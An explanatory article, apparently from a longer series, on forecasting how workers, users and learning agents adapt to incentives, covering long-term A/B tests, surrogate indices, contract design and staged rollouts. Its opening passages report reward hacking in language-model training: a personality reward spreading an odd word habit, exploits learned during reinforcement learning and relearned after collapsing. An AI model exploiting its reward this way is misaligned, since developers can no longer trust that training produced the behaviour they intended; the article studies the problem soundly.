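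In November 2025, OpenAI first noticed that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before GPT-5.1. The increase did not seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after a larger increase in GPT-5.4 some months later. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the uses of "goblin". During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality, even though the reward did not apply to them.

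In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality, and mentions of creatures fell. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and the model showed the habit again. OpenAI then added an instruction to suppress it. The company's account, published in April, includes no results from a model trained entirely after the correction, so it doesn't establish that the correction lasts.

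Khalifa and colleagues had more success by acting earlier, removing all exploits from the examples before training Qwen2.5-7B. The exploit rate then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried. This shows that clean data can stop an exploit from forming, but not that a model will give up one it has already learned. Some penalties reduce visible exploitation without removing it.

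A fall in the exploit rate may also be temporary. In several of Golechha and colleagues' long runs, the reward collapsed to near zero, and the model later relearned the exploit more robustly. Nobody had corrected the reward in the meantime, and the researchers could not explain the collapse or the recovery.

Qi and colleagues write that exploits are very hard to eliminate when a model goes through a lot of reinforcement learning. Anthropic has said that eliminating them becomes harder as models advance, and that it is repairing or removing training environments that reward misbehaviour. In separate work on automated ways to correct alignment failures, Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

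## Can adapted behaviour be predicted from a short test?

A firm that changes its pay contract may have to wait more than a year to see how its workers adapt, whereas a machine-learning team that suspects an exploit can often keep training the model to see whether one appears. The firm would therefore like to predict adapted behaviour from early results. It can do this in several ways, but the quicker ones require stronger assumptions.

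### How often do effects reverse?

Online platforms have the most experience with this problem because they run thousands of A/B tests a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Tests on these platforms typically last three days to three months, but the platforms care most about results over a quarter or a year.

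Most participants thought that an effect seldom changes sign after a test ends, although its size often changes. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, the two-week and two-month results led to the same decision 95% of the time. Facebook found one of the exceptions when it switched off, for a random group of users, some of the ranking rules that held back clickbait and similar content. After a month these users were more active than the others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

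This is only weak evidence about pay contracts. Two months is short. Platforms also usually stop tests with very large effects early, so their long tests are not a representative sample. Users of a website rarely earn money by finding a loophole in it. Pay contracts may be closer to the exceptions, which included price changes and aggressive attempts to raise revenue.

### Experienced workers and new starters

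The most direct way to learn about adapted behaviour is to keep the two groups on different contracts for longer. But the gap between them can change for reasons other than adaptation, such as a busy season that gives workers on the new contract more chance to earn. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, faced this problem at Google when studying whether people become less willing to click on search advertisements after seeing many poor ones. The change in people's habits was small compared with ordinary fluctuations in the effect of the ads. They found it practically impossible to correct for those fluctuations statistically, so they redesigned the experiment.

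In Google's design, one group of users sees a new selection of ads for months. A second group sees the same selection, but Google picks new people for this group every day from a large pool of users who normally see the old selection. On any given day, the two groups see the same kind of ads and differ only in what they saw before, so any difference in how often they click must come from that earlier experience.

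A firm can do something similar by starting groups of workers on a new contract at different times. Here is an invented example.

| Workers | Weekly units each in January | Weekly units each in April |
|---|---|---|
| Old contract throughout | 100 | 100 |
| New contract from January | 105 | 112 |
| New contract from April | 100 | 108 |

Three months of experience with the new contract added 4 units to output. In April, the January starters produced 112 units, while the April starters, who had just switched, produced 108. The gap between the January starters and the workers on the old contract grew by 7 units, from 5 to 12, but 3 of those units reflect a larger immediate response to the new contract in April (8 units) than in January (5 units).

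Google also used a simpler version, in which both groups return to the same treatment after several months and the researchers look for any remaining difference. This would detect learned skills, because a worker who has learned to work faster will still be faster after returning to the old contract. But it could miss adverse learning completely, because workers would stop using an exploit that pays only under the new contract when that contract ended. A firm worried about exploits should therefore compare the groups while both are on the new contract.

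Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to Google's ads, typically for about three months each. In each case, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. The long-term effects were strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads it showed there by about half over two years. The team concluded that short tests can wrongly suggest that showing more ads always brings in more money.

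### What can go wrong with the comparison

Workers are easier to follow than web users, whom researchers often identify only by a browser cookie that may not last. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a Microsoft paper, discusses this problem and survivorship bias, which also affects studies of workers.

Suppose half of the January starters produce 90 units a week and the other half 120, which gives the average of 105. By April, a third of the slower half have left, which raises the average among those who remain to 108, although nobody has improved. The April starters have had no time to leave, so the comparison would include these 3 units in the estimated effect of experience.

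The firm can avoid this by including everyone it originally assigned and recording zero output for those who left. That gives a fair estimate of the whole group's output, but it no longer shows how much each worker learned. It also understates output if the firm replaces people who leave.

January starters who find an exploit may also tell their colleagues about it, and the April starters may then use it from their first day. If so, the two groups will behave alike, and the firm could wrongly conclude that no learning has taken place. The firm could still detect the exploit's effect by comparing both groups with workers on the old contract, if it can measure genuine output.

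New starters may also work harder at first out of goodwill. If this adds 4 units to their output in April, and the January starters have lost that goodwill but gained 4 units from skill, the difference between the groups is zero. The comparison measures the total effect of time spent on the contract, so the firm needs other evidence to separate the causes.

Assigning people a pay contract for a single day, as Google can with ads, would also change how they respond to it. Unless each group believes its new terms will last, it may rush to take advantage of them, as the families in the income experiments did.

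### Twenty-one months of advertisements

Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran one of the longest large experiments of this kind, reported in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The experiment randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to ten groups and varied how many ads interrupted their music from June 2014 to April 2016. The listeners were not working under a contract, but they heard ads in exchange for free music and could respond to more ads by listening less.

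In practice, the group with the most ads heard about five an hour and the group with the fewest about 2.7. The gap between their listening times widened for a year and mostly stabilised after 12 to 15 months. In the final month, the group with the most ads listened 2.9% less than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened 1.8% more.

At the start of Pandora's experiment, a 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02%. By the end, it reduced listening by 0.07%. A test lasting a month or two would therefore have found about a third of the eventual response. Pandora phased in the extra ads over the first six weeks, which may have made the earliest estimates slightly too small, but the phase-in cannot explain why the effect kept growing for a year.

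About 40% of the fall in listening came from people who had stopped listening by the final month. Goli and colleagues counted these people as listening for zero hours. Excluding them would have left out this part of the response.

The response tripled, but this would not necessarily have changed Pandora's decision. On the early estimate, 10% more ads an hour reduces listening by 0.2%, so listeners hear about 9.8% more ads in total. On the final estimate, listening falls by 0.7% and they hear about 9.2% more. If advertisers paid the same for each ad, revenue would be only slightly lower on the final estimate. Errors in predicting behaviour matter most when a contract is close to breaking even, as in the earlier examples of piece rates.

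Pandora later ran an 18-month experiment on more than seven million users. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that listening took over a year to stabilise, as before, but the number of people buying ad-free subscriptions stabilised in less than six months. So the same change can require a longer test for one kind of behaviour than for another.

### Extending the curve

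If adaptation has already begun, its early course may show where it will end. Hohnhold and colleagues found that exponential curves described their ten changes reasonably well. Along such a curve, each month closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the final level. If the effect of experience is L₁ after one month and L₂ after two, the final effect is

L = L₁² / (2L₁ − L₂).

An effect of 2 units after one month and 3 after two implies a final effect of 4. But the formula is very sensitive to measurement errors. Measuring the two-month effect as 3.2 would raise the forecast to 5, and measuring it as 2.8 would lower it to 3.3.

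Google could make better predictions because the learning rate was roughly the same for all ten changes, so it had less to estimate from each new test. A firm with similar experience of earlier contracts could apply the learning rate from those contracts to a new one. The Pandora results suggest caution, though, because listening and subscriptions adjusted at quite different speeds on the same platform.

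The fitted curve must also have the right shape. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a test on Microsoft's msn.com in which clicks on a changed button jumped and then fell as people learned what it now did. An exponential curve can describe this kind of steady approach to a new level. But an exponential fitted to the long period of little change in the two-action example of reinforcement learning would not have predicted the sudden shift to the exploit.

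### The surrogate index

The simplest forecast is that the later effect will equal the early one. Sigerson and colleagues report that this forecast is often hard to improve on. They add that participants mostly judged forecasts by whether they led to the right decision, which is easier than predicting the size of the effect correctly.

A firm with older records can try to do better by using them to learn how early results relate to later ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, give the standard method. A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. The firm collects several of them, such as a worker's sales, returns and customer complaints in the first month. If s denotes these measurements and Y the result a year later, the firm uses its older records to estimate

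h(s) = E[Y | s],

the average later result of people whose early measurements were s. It then calculates h for each person in the test and compares the averages:

predicted effect = average h(s) under the test contract − average h(s) under the status quo contract.

Suppose that, in older records, workers who produce s units a week in their first month produce an average of 10 + 0.9s a year later. In the test, first-month output averages 110 units a week under the new contract and 100 under the old. The predicted later averages are 109 and 100, so the predicted effect is 9 units a week. The prediction can also take account of characteristics that workers had before the test, such as age.

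The method gives the right answer under three conditions.

- Assignment to the contracts is random, or at least random among people with the same recorded characteristics.
- Among people with the same early measurements, the contract makes no further difference to the later result. This is the surrogacy condition.
- The relation between early and later results is the same in the older records as in the test. This is the comparability condition. The records must also include people with early measurements like those in the test, so they can't provide a forecast for a contract that raises output beyond anything seen before.

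Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme at four sites in California, where they had nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and predicted them using the relation between early and long-term results at the other three sites. With six quarters of early records, they came close to the programme's actual effect on employment over 36 quarters. The standard error of their estimate was 35% smaller than that of an estimate from the long-term data.

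One hope is that researchers will build a library of surrogate indices that have worked in several studies. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) warns that an accurate prediction in one experiment does not guarantee accurate predictions in others. Sigerson and colleagues similarly found general agreement that an index works well only for tests of the same kind. An index that works for job training may be of little use for commissions.

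### When nobody has found the exploit yet

An exploit that workers discover after the test breaks the second and third conditions. In the example, suppose that in the fourth month some workers on the new contract discover a way to be paid for worthless units. A year after the start, 40% of them are using it and produce 30 fewer genuine units a week each, while the rest produce the predicted 109. The average is

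0.6 × 109 + 0.4 × 79 = 97.

The new contract has reduced genuine output by 3 units instead of raising it by 9. The first month's data are the same whether or not anyone later discovers the exploit, so the firm cannot use them to predict whether anyone will.

Let m(s) be the later result that workers with early measurements s achieve under the new contract. If the old relation still holds for the control group, the prediction is too high by the average of h(s) − m(s), which is 12 units here. The older records describe h but contain nothing about m, because nobody in them worked under the new contract.

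Adding workers to the test would not move the estimate of 9 units closer to −3. Sigerson and colleagues point out that confidence intervals from a surrogate index are often much narrower than those from the long-term outcome. The surrogate-index intervals reflect sampling error but not the chance that the conditions are false.

h predicts the same later result for workers who pad their output during the test as for workers who really produce more. Athey and colleagues give a similar example with clickbait. If people who clicked on informative ads in the past often went on to buy, an index based on clicks will overrate an ad that attracts clicks without interesting anyone in the product. They suggest adding other measurements, such as time spent on the seller's website. For a pay contract, these could include returns and complaints, but they would only help detect exploits that affect them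 during the test.

The firm's own managers can exploit an index too. Sigerson and colleagues describe a platform where people who are active seven days after the start of a test tend to be active after 60 days. A team could raise seven-day activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but seven-day activity would then no longer predict activity after 60 days.

Firms also can't check surrogacy with the data they usually have, because older records don't cover the new contract and the test doesn't measure the later outcome. Recent work suggests that surrogacy often fails. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) states that treatments often affect the later outcome through channels that bypass the surrogate, and *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) presents a clear violation in real experimental data.

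### Learning the relation from past experiments

The older records can also mislead because ambitious workers may sell more both in their first month and a year later, which makes early sales look like a cause of later success. A contract that raises early sales doesn't make workers more ambitious, so it may not raise their later sales. Pandora's records were misleading in a similar way, since they suggested that more ads would reduce subscriptions, while the experiment showed an increase.

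*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) deals with this kind of unobserved confounding. *What Should an Experiment Measure?* (2026) examines what to measure in a short experiment so that the results, combined with existing data, reveal the long-term effect. The second approach is for treatments that some people have already received outside the experiment, so it may help a firm adopt a contract that its competitors have used for years, but a new kind of contract has no such history.

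The participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop preferred to estimate the relation from earlier long-running experiments. Google did this when it built a model to predict long-term changes in clicking from short-term measurements. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on drove these changes. But each long study gave the model only one data point, and the effects of changing the page layout were much harder to predict than those of changing the ads.

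Estimating an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and few firms have that many. Chance differences between groups also create false relations between early and later results. If a test group happens to contain more hard-working people, both its early and later results will look good, even if the treatment had no effect. Researchers can correct for this by splitting each experiment at random into two halves and using early results from one half and later results from the other.

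### Contracts that stay in force

The job-training programme was a favourable case for a surrogate index because training ends, whereas a pay contract keeps affecting workers after the test. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2023) shows that when a treatment continues in this way, the index estimates the effect of stopping it when the early measurements are taken.

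Suppose that each month on a new contract adds 1 unit to a worker's weekly output, and that she keeps 80% of the gain she had the month before. After two months, her gain is 0.8 × 1 + 1 = 1.8 units. In the older records, nobody is on the new contract, so gains shrink by 20% a month and nothing replaces them. An index based on these records would therefore predict a gain of only 1.8 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.2 units, after twelve months, but if the contract stays in force, the gain will be about 4.7 units.

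Tran and colleagues instead use the test to learn how people change from one period to the next under each treatment, then project those changes forward. They describe each person by a state, such as current output and skill. The value of being in state s under treatment a is

q(s, a) = E[y | s, a] + γE[q(s′, a′)],

where y is the result in this period, s′ and a′ are the next period's state and treatment, and γ is a discount factor. Reinforcement-learning researchers use the same equation to evaluate a policy from recorded data. In the example, the firm would see that workers on the new contract gain 1 unit a month and keep 80% of what they had, so it could predict the gain of 4.7 units.

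Their method doesn't require older records or surrogacy, but it makes two other strong assumptions. One is the Markov property, which requires that a person's current state and treatment contain everything in her past that affects what happens next. Imagine two workers who both produce 110 units, one because she has become more skilled and the other because he is pleased with his raise. If the state contains only output, the method predicts the same future output for both, although his extra output will probably fade.

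The other assumption is stationarity, which means that the difference between the groups must keep evolving by the same rules as during the test. A new exploit that only the treated group can use violates this assumption, but a recession that affects both groups equally does not. The test must also include people in the states that will matter later. If it takes six months to become an expert under the new contract, an eight-week test includes no experts for the firm to study.

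Tran and colleagues tested their method on simulated data. In *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed a related method for lasting changes and tested it on two experiments at WeChat, a Chinese social network, each with over a million users. Their method predicted the long-term effects better than existing methods. According to Tran and colleagues, it assumes that both the changes in state and their effects on the outcome are linear, which rules out a sudden rise in the use of an exploit.

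### Modelling the agents' reasoning

The methods described so far predict later results from patterns in earlier ones. Toulis and Parkes (2015), in *Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory*, add a model of why agents act as they do. They study markets where agents respond to each other, such as ad auctions. A test in such a market covers only some of the agents for a limited time, so the platform has to extrapolate to what will happen after all agents have been under the new rules for a long time.

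In the model, each agent follows one of a fixed set of behaviours, which researchers can't observe directly. One part gives the probability that an agent with a given behaviour takes each action under given rules. The other describes how the share of agents following each behaviour changes over time.

Suppose that workers new to a contract produce 100 units a week, workers who have mastered it produce 120, and 30% of the remaining newcomers master it each month. If everyone starts as a newcomer, 51% have mastered it after two months and average output is 110.2. The firm can predict that average output will eventually approach 120. It would learn the 30% rate from the test, provided it was right about how newcomers and workers who have mastered the contract behave.

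Besides the fixed set of behaviours, the method requires two assumptions about the experiment. First, agents' initial mix of behaviours must not depend on who will be assigned to which rules. Second, given the rules a group faces and how its behaviour has developed so far, the assignment must have no further effect on its behaviour. The second assumption is violated if a worker slows down because his friends got a better contract, or if a worker holds back because she knows the firm is testing a new rate.

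Toulis and Parkes tested the method on data from an older laboratory experiment by Rapoport and Boebel. Forty people played a game in pairs, with five possible actions. Each person played one of two versions, which had different payoffs, for four periods of 60 rounds. Toulis and Parkes used the first three periods to predict the fourth, which they treated as the long term.

They assumed three behaviours. An agent at level 0 chooses at random. An agent at level 1 expects to face level-0 opponents and chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is its expected payoff and λ determines how strongly payoffs influence the choice. An agent at level 2 does the same but expects to face level-1 opponents. After a transformation that keeps the shares between 0 and 1, the model for how they change is

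w_t = ψ₁ + ψ₂w_(t−1) + ψ₃ε_t,

where w_t represents the mix of behaviours in period t and ε_t is random noise. The computer draws many possible values for the unknown numbers and simulates how behaviour would develop under each. It then averages the predictions, giving more weight to those that fit the first three periods well.

Toulis and Parkes turned the game into a policy question by supposing that players paid the designer a fee for each action. For each of 25 random sets of fees, they asked how switching from one version of the game to the other would change the designer's revenue.

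| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| Toulis and Parkes's model | 0.045 | 0.21 |
| Difference between the games in period 3 | 0.185 | 0.43 |
| Change in that difference since period 1 | 0.361 | 0.60 |

The model did clearly better than the alternatives, but its typical error of 0.21 is still large, because the fees were between 0 and 1 and the true effect could not exceed 1 in either direction. The method in the last row is also a weak benchmark. Players were already responding to their game in period 1, so subtracting the difference in that period removes part of the effect the method is supposed to predict.

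The 25 sets of fees are not 25 independent tests, because they all use the same 40 people's choices. The long term was only one more period of the same game, and the players could not invent actions beyond the five they were given. Toulis and Parkes acknowledge that the accuracy of such models is unsettled and that a fixed list of behaviours is a limitation.

### Adaptation that has not begun

A long-running group can warn a firm about an exploit early, but a small group may need a long head start. At the discovery rate assumed earlier (0.0005 per agent per week), 100 workers who start six months before everyone else have about a 73% chance of finding the exploit first.

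A test in which nobody finds an exploit only loosely limits how high the discovery rate could be. After eight weeks with 100 workers, the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.0037 per worker per week, assuming that it would have noticed any discovery. At that rate, 5,000 workers would make almost 19 discoveries in the first week. To be 95% confident that 5,000 workers had no more than a 5% chance of finding the exploit within a year, the firm would need about 15 million worker-weeks without a discovery, nearly 60 times the number those workers would complete in that year.

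A surrogate index cannot detect an exploit until it affects the early measurements. Tran and colleagues' method can do slightly better in a large test. If three workers out of thousands have started to use an exploit, the firm can estimate how often workers start using it and project that rate forward, although the projection will be too low if workers learn the exploit from each other. The estimated rate will be zero if no worker in the test has started using it.

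Toulis and Parkes's approach can predict an action that nobody has taken yet, because it calculates choices from payoffs. Suppose honest work pays 1 and a known exploit pays 2. The formula for level-1 agents predicts that they will choose the exploit 73% of the time if λ = 1 and 95% of the time if λ = 3. The firm can estimate λ from how workers respond to other differences in pay. But somebody must first think of the exploit and add it to the list of actions, and the formula doesn't predict how long workers will take to discover it.

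## Can tests and contracts be designed so that later adaptation does less harm?

A firm that can't predict how its agents will adapt can still choose a contract that gives them little to gain from adapting in ways that hurt the firm. It can also extend the contract gradually and check what it is paying for.

### Bonuses and piece rates

Suppose a knife seller on a fixed wage gets a $150 bonus if she sells 80 sets in a month. As in the earlier example, selling y sets in a week takes effort worth y²/4 dollars to her. The table shows how many sets she sells in the last week of the month, compared with a seller on a piece rate of $10 a set.

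| Sold in the first three weeks | Still needed for the bonus | Sold in the last week, bonus | Sold in the last week, piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 70 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 56 | 24 | 24 | 20 |
| 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |

With the bonus, the seller stops once she has sold 80 sets and gives up if she is more than 24 sets short. The piece rate pays the same for every set, so her past sales don't affect her effort.

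She can also move sales between months. If she normally sells 60 sets a month, she never earns the bonus. But if she holds back 20 orders in March and enters them in April, she records 40 sets and then 80, and collects $150 without selling anything extra. She would gain nothing by moving orders under a piece rate. A one-month test can't reveal this behaviour, because she needs two months to carry it out.

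This weakens the case for the $20 bonus, which looked better than a higher piece rate in the first example. There, 40% of sellers had 20-set weeks. If they learned to record ten sets one week and 30 the next, half of that group would collect the bonus each week, which would cost the company an extra $4 a week per seller, averaged over all sellers.

Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, showed that under certain conditions the best contract is linear, meaning pay rises by the same amount for each additional unit. In their model, the agent sees results accumulate and can adjust his effort at any time. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a simple version in which the agent sells either one unit or nothing in each period, and the firm pays him at the end based on the whole record. The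 best contract gives him the same base pay and the same reward for a sale in every period, so his total pay depends only on how many units he sold, not on when he sold them.

The proof assumes that the agent's attitude to risk doesn't change as his earnings grow (constant absolute risk aversion) and that his effort has a financial cost. The conditions of work also stay the same from period to period, so the model has no room for learning. If output varies randomly with variance σ², and each unit is worth $1 to the firm, the best piece rate is

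α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″),

where r measures how much the agent dislikes risk and c″ is the curvature of his effort cost. Since 1/c″ is his response to a stronger incentive, a firm could estimate it with an A/B test. If rσ² is 1 and a test on new workers gives c″ = 1, the best rate is 50 cents. If c″ falls to 0.5 once they know the job, the best rate becomes 67 cents. A linear contract removes the reason to time sales, but the firm may still set the wrong rate.

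### Padding under a piece rate

A linear contract also doesn't stop an agent from inflating the measure. The worker in the earlier example who padded his output was on a piece rate, so each false unit earned him as much as a real one.

Holmström describes the problem with a model in which measured output is e₁ + e₂, but the firm values only e₁. Here e₁ is real work and e₂ is manipulation. To see what adverse learning does, let real work cost the agent e₁²/2 and manipulation cost him e₂²/(2m), where m is how easy manipulation is. At a piece rate of α, he chooses e₁ = α and e₂ = mα. The total gain to the firm and the agent is

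α − (1 + m)α²/2,

which is highest when α = 1/(1 + m).

If new workers know no tricks, m is zero and the best rate is the full $1. If they later find manipulation as easy as real work, m is 1 and the best rate is 50 cents. Keeping the rate at $1 would then eliminate the entire gain, because the effort spent on real and false output would cost as much as the real output was worth. The best rate after workers adapt can therefore be higher than the best rate in the test if they get better at real work, or lower if they get better at manipulation.

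The harm from later adaptation depends on how hard manipulation is compared with real improvement. Georgiadis (2022), in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, gives the example of Volkswagen, which promised its executives and engineers generous rewards for meeting American sales targets. They found it easier to disguise the emissions of diesel engines than to improve the cars.

Besides lowering the rate, a firm can delay part of the pay until it knows more. For example, it could hold back commission until customers can no longer return the goods, so that sales to friends who send them back earn nothing. This works only for manipulation that the firm eventually discovers, and honest workers also have to wait for their money.

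### Keeping agents uncertain about the weights

When a firm values two kinds of work, it can keep agents uncertain about which one will pay more. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, analyse an agent who has two tasks and knows which is easier for him, while the firm does not. The firm wants a reasonable amount of effort on both. If it announces a linear contract, or even offers a choice of several, it can't get both the agents who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier to work on both tasks.

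Suppose an agent can score ten points, divided between quantity and quality. If the firm pays $2 a point for each, he earns $20 however he divides them, so he picks the easier task. Now suppose the firm announces that, after he has done the work, it will toss a coin to decide which measure earns $3 a point and which earns $1. If he puts everything into quantity, he gets either $30 or $10, but if he divides the points evenly, he gets $20 for certain. An agent who dislikes risk therefore has a reason to do both tasks.

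If quality is a little harder for him, he might divide the points 6 to 4 and earn either $22 or $18. The firm then has to compensate him for the remaining risk. Ederer and colleagues show that a transparent contract can always produce the same total effort with less risk, so uncertainty is worthwhile only if the firm gains more from the better balance than it pays for the extra risk. Uncertainty works best when agents only slightly prefer one task, strongly dislike risk, and do work whose two parts are worth much more together than separately. If the firm already knows which task the agent prefers, or the agent hardly minds risk, a transparent contract is better.

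The result is theoretical, and the model covers a single choice of effort, but it suggests that agents can adapt to secrecy more easily than to randomness. The Polish bank kept its method for setting targets secret, and some managers still learned to predict the targets. A new coin toss each month would give them no pattern to learn. Neither secrecy nor randomness helps against an exploit that raises both measures at once.

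Random weights would also have little effect on a standard reinforcement-learning agent. It maximises average reward, and the average of $3 and $1 is $2, so its best policy is the same as with fixed weights of $2 unless the designer builds in a dislike of risk.

### Changing the terms as the agent learns

A principal can also profit from slow adaptation by planning to change the contract. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study this for agents that follow a no-regret rule. An agent's regret after T rounds is what the best single action would have earned in all of them, minus what the agent actually earned:

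Regret = max_a Σ_t u_t(a) − Σ_t u_t(a_t).

u_t(a) is the payoff from action a in round t, and a_t is the action the agent took. A rule is no-regret if the average regret per round approaches zero as T grows. Many common rules of this kind are also mean-based, which means that they rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well behind the best.

In their main example, scaled up here to dollars, a successful project is worth $60 to the principal. The agent can make no effort and always fail, make some effort at a cost of $10 and succeed half the time, or make full effort at a cost of $30 and always succeed. The principal's best fixed contract pays either $20 or $40 for a success, and both give her a profit of $20 a round.

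The principal can do better by paying slightly more than $40 for the first 50 rounds and nothing for the next 50. The table shows what each level of effort would have earned the agent in total.

| After round | No effort | Some effort | Full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| 60 | $0 | $400 | $200 |
| 100 | $0 | $0 | −$1,000 |

The agent makes full effort until round 50, when the pay stops. The average payoff from full effort over all rounds so far then quickly drops below that from partial effort, which stays high enough that the agent keeps choosing partial effort until round 100. The principal earns $20 a round in the first half and $30 in the second, an average of $25. Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract and prove that, among linear contracts, a free-fall contract is always optimal against a mean-based agent. In some settings, both sides earn more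 than under the best fixed contract.

If a firm began testing a no-pay contract at round 51, its profit would rise by half and stay at that level for 50 rounds. If the firm then adopted the contract, the agent would stop working. This is an extreme case of a short test that measures habits formed under the old terms.

The free-fall contract also depends on the principal knowing when the relationship will end. If it lasts 200 rounds and the pay still stops after 50, her average profit is only $12.50. Guruganesh and colleagues show that even moderate uncertainty about the end date greatly reduces the advantage she can guarantee.

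The agent in the example has no regret in the technical sense, because no single action taken in every round would have earned it more than the zero it earned overall. But it would have saved $500 by making no effort in the 50 unpaid rounds. Swap regret counts this loss, because it measures what the agent would have gained by replacing one action with another in every round where it chose the first. Against an agent with no swap regret, the principal can't do better in the long run than with the best fixed contract.

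Recent work qualifies this protection. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) states that a no-regret rule is safe from such manipulation only if it has no swap regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds that the protection can take effect very slowly, and that agents need stronger rules when some players have private information. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) shows that the protection can also fail for groups, giving an example in which a third player can exploit two agents together even though each has no swap regret.

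The principal's position is also less secure than the free-fall example suggests. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that she can't always learn from repeated interaction how to steer a no-regret agent unless she knows more about its algorithm. The free-fall result applies better to software that learns only from past payoffs than to people, who will usually stop work the same day they read that the pay has stopped.

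### How long should a firm wait between revisions?

Most firms revise a contract because the results have changed, but agents may still be responding to the last revision. Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem called performative prediction, in which a model's predictions change the behaviour it predicts. For example, a bank's credit-scoring model leads applicants to change how they use their credit cards.

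Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, allow people to respond gradually. If d is the population's current behaviour and θ is the model in force, its next behaviour is

d′ = Tr(d; θ).

Tr is a fixed rule that the institution doesn't know. Brown and colleagues compare retraining the model in every round with waiting until behaviour has nearly settled before each retraining. Both approaches lead to a stable point, where the model fits the behaviour it produces, if people don't respond too strongly. For retraining every round, the condition is

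ε(1 + β/γ) < 1,

where ε limits how strongly behaviour depends on its previous state and on the model, and β and γ describe the measure of prediction error.

One of their examples translates easily into sales targets. Each time a firm revises its target, it sets it equal to the previous month's average sales, and sales then follow

new sales = 10 + 0.4 × last month's sales + 0.4 × target.

Sales start at 40 and eventually settle at 50. The table shows how long it takes to close 99% of the gap.

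| Target revised | Number of revisions | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 21 | 21 |
| Every four months | 12 | 46 |

Waiting requires fewer revisions but takes more than twice as long. Brown and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation of loan applicants when people responded weakly or moderately. They divided the applicants into three groups, two of which responded to older versions of the model. Retraining every third round reached the stable point with fewer retrainings, but retraining every round always reached it sooner.

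Waiting for sales to settle before each revision doesn't help if the response is too strong. With 0.6 in place of both 0.4s, each revision is 20% larger than the last if the firm revises monthly, and 50% larger if it waits. The firm would instead have to change how it sets targets.

Contracts differ from this model in ways that favour waiting longer between revisions. A firm that revises every month never sees adapted behaviour under any one contract until the whole process has settled. Frequent revisions also encourage the ratchet effect. The stable point guarantees only that the firm's predictions are accurate, so workers could still be padding their figures if the firm predicts the padding correctly.

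Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to check whether a fixed response rule exists. A newly discovered exploit would change the rule. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows behaviour to depend in any way on all the models deployed so far, but it offers only the weaker guarantee that no single alternative model would have predicted the recorded behaviour better. People might have behaved differently under that alternative.

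One compromise is to keep revising the incentive in small steps. In *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026), a planner adjusts incentives more slowly than agents adapt, and over time their behaviour gets closer to what it would be if they had fully adapted to the current incentive. This avoids long waits, but it requires agents to move steadily towards their adapted behaviour, which the bidders who were still overpaying after three months don't seem to have done.

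### Extending a contract in stages

A staged roll-out limits how many people are on a contract when somebody finds an exploit. Suppose a firm with 5,000 workers puts 100 on the new contract for eight weeks, then 500 for eight weeks, then everyone. At the discovery rate assumed earlier of 0.0005 per worker per week, there is a 91% chance that somebody finds the exploit before the final stage.

The delay costs money if the contract is sound. In the earlier example, the new rate raised profit by 19 per worker per week, so keeping 4,500 workers off it for the second eight weeks costs 684,000. If all 5,000 workers padded their output, the firm would lose 138,000 a week compared with the old rate, so the second stage costs about as much as five weeks of universal padding. It is easiest to justify if padding could otherwise continue unnoticed for months.

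There is some evidence, notably from Google's comparison groups, that firms can measure adaptation by starting a contract at different times for different groups. The German bakery chain's later extension of its bonus also helped to rule out a rapid fade in the bonus's effect. The claim that a staged rollout lets firms catch exploits in time rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence. If a firm rewrites the contract between stages, it loses much of the benefit of staging, because nobody has worked for long under the final version.

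### Auditing real output

The firm also has to notice the exploit, and its ordinary records may not show it. Managers at the American bank Wells Fargo earned bonuses for selling extra products to existing customers. According to Holmström, this business grew steadily and was highly profitable for a time. As the bank tightened its sales goals, some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The sales figures included these accounts even though they had no real activity. The accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million, but they cost it $185 million in penalties and damaged its reputation.

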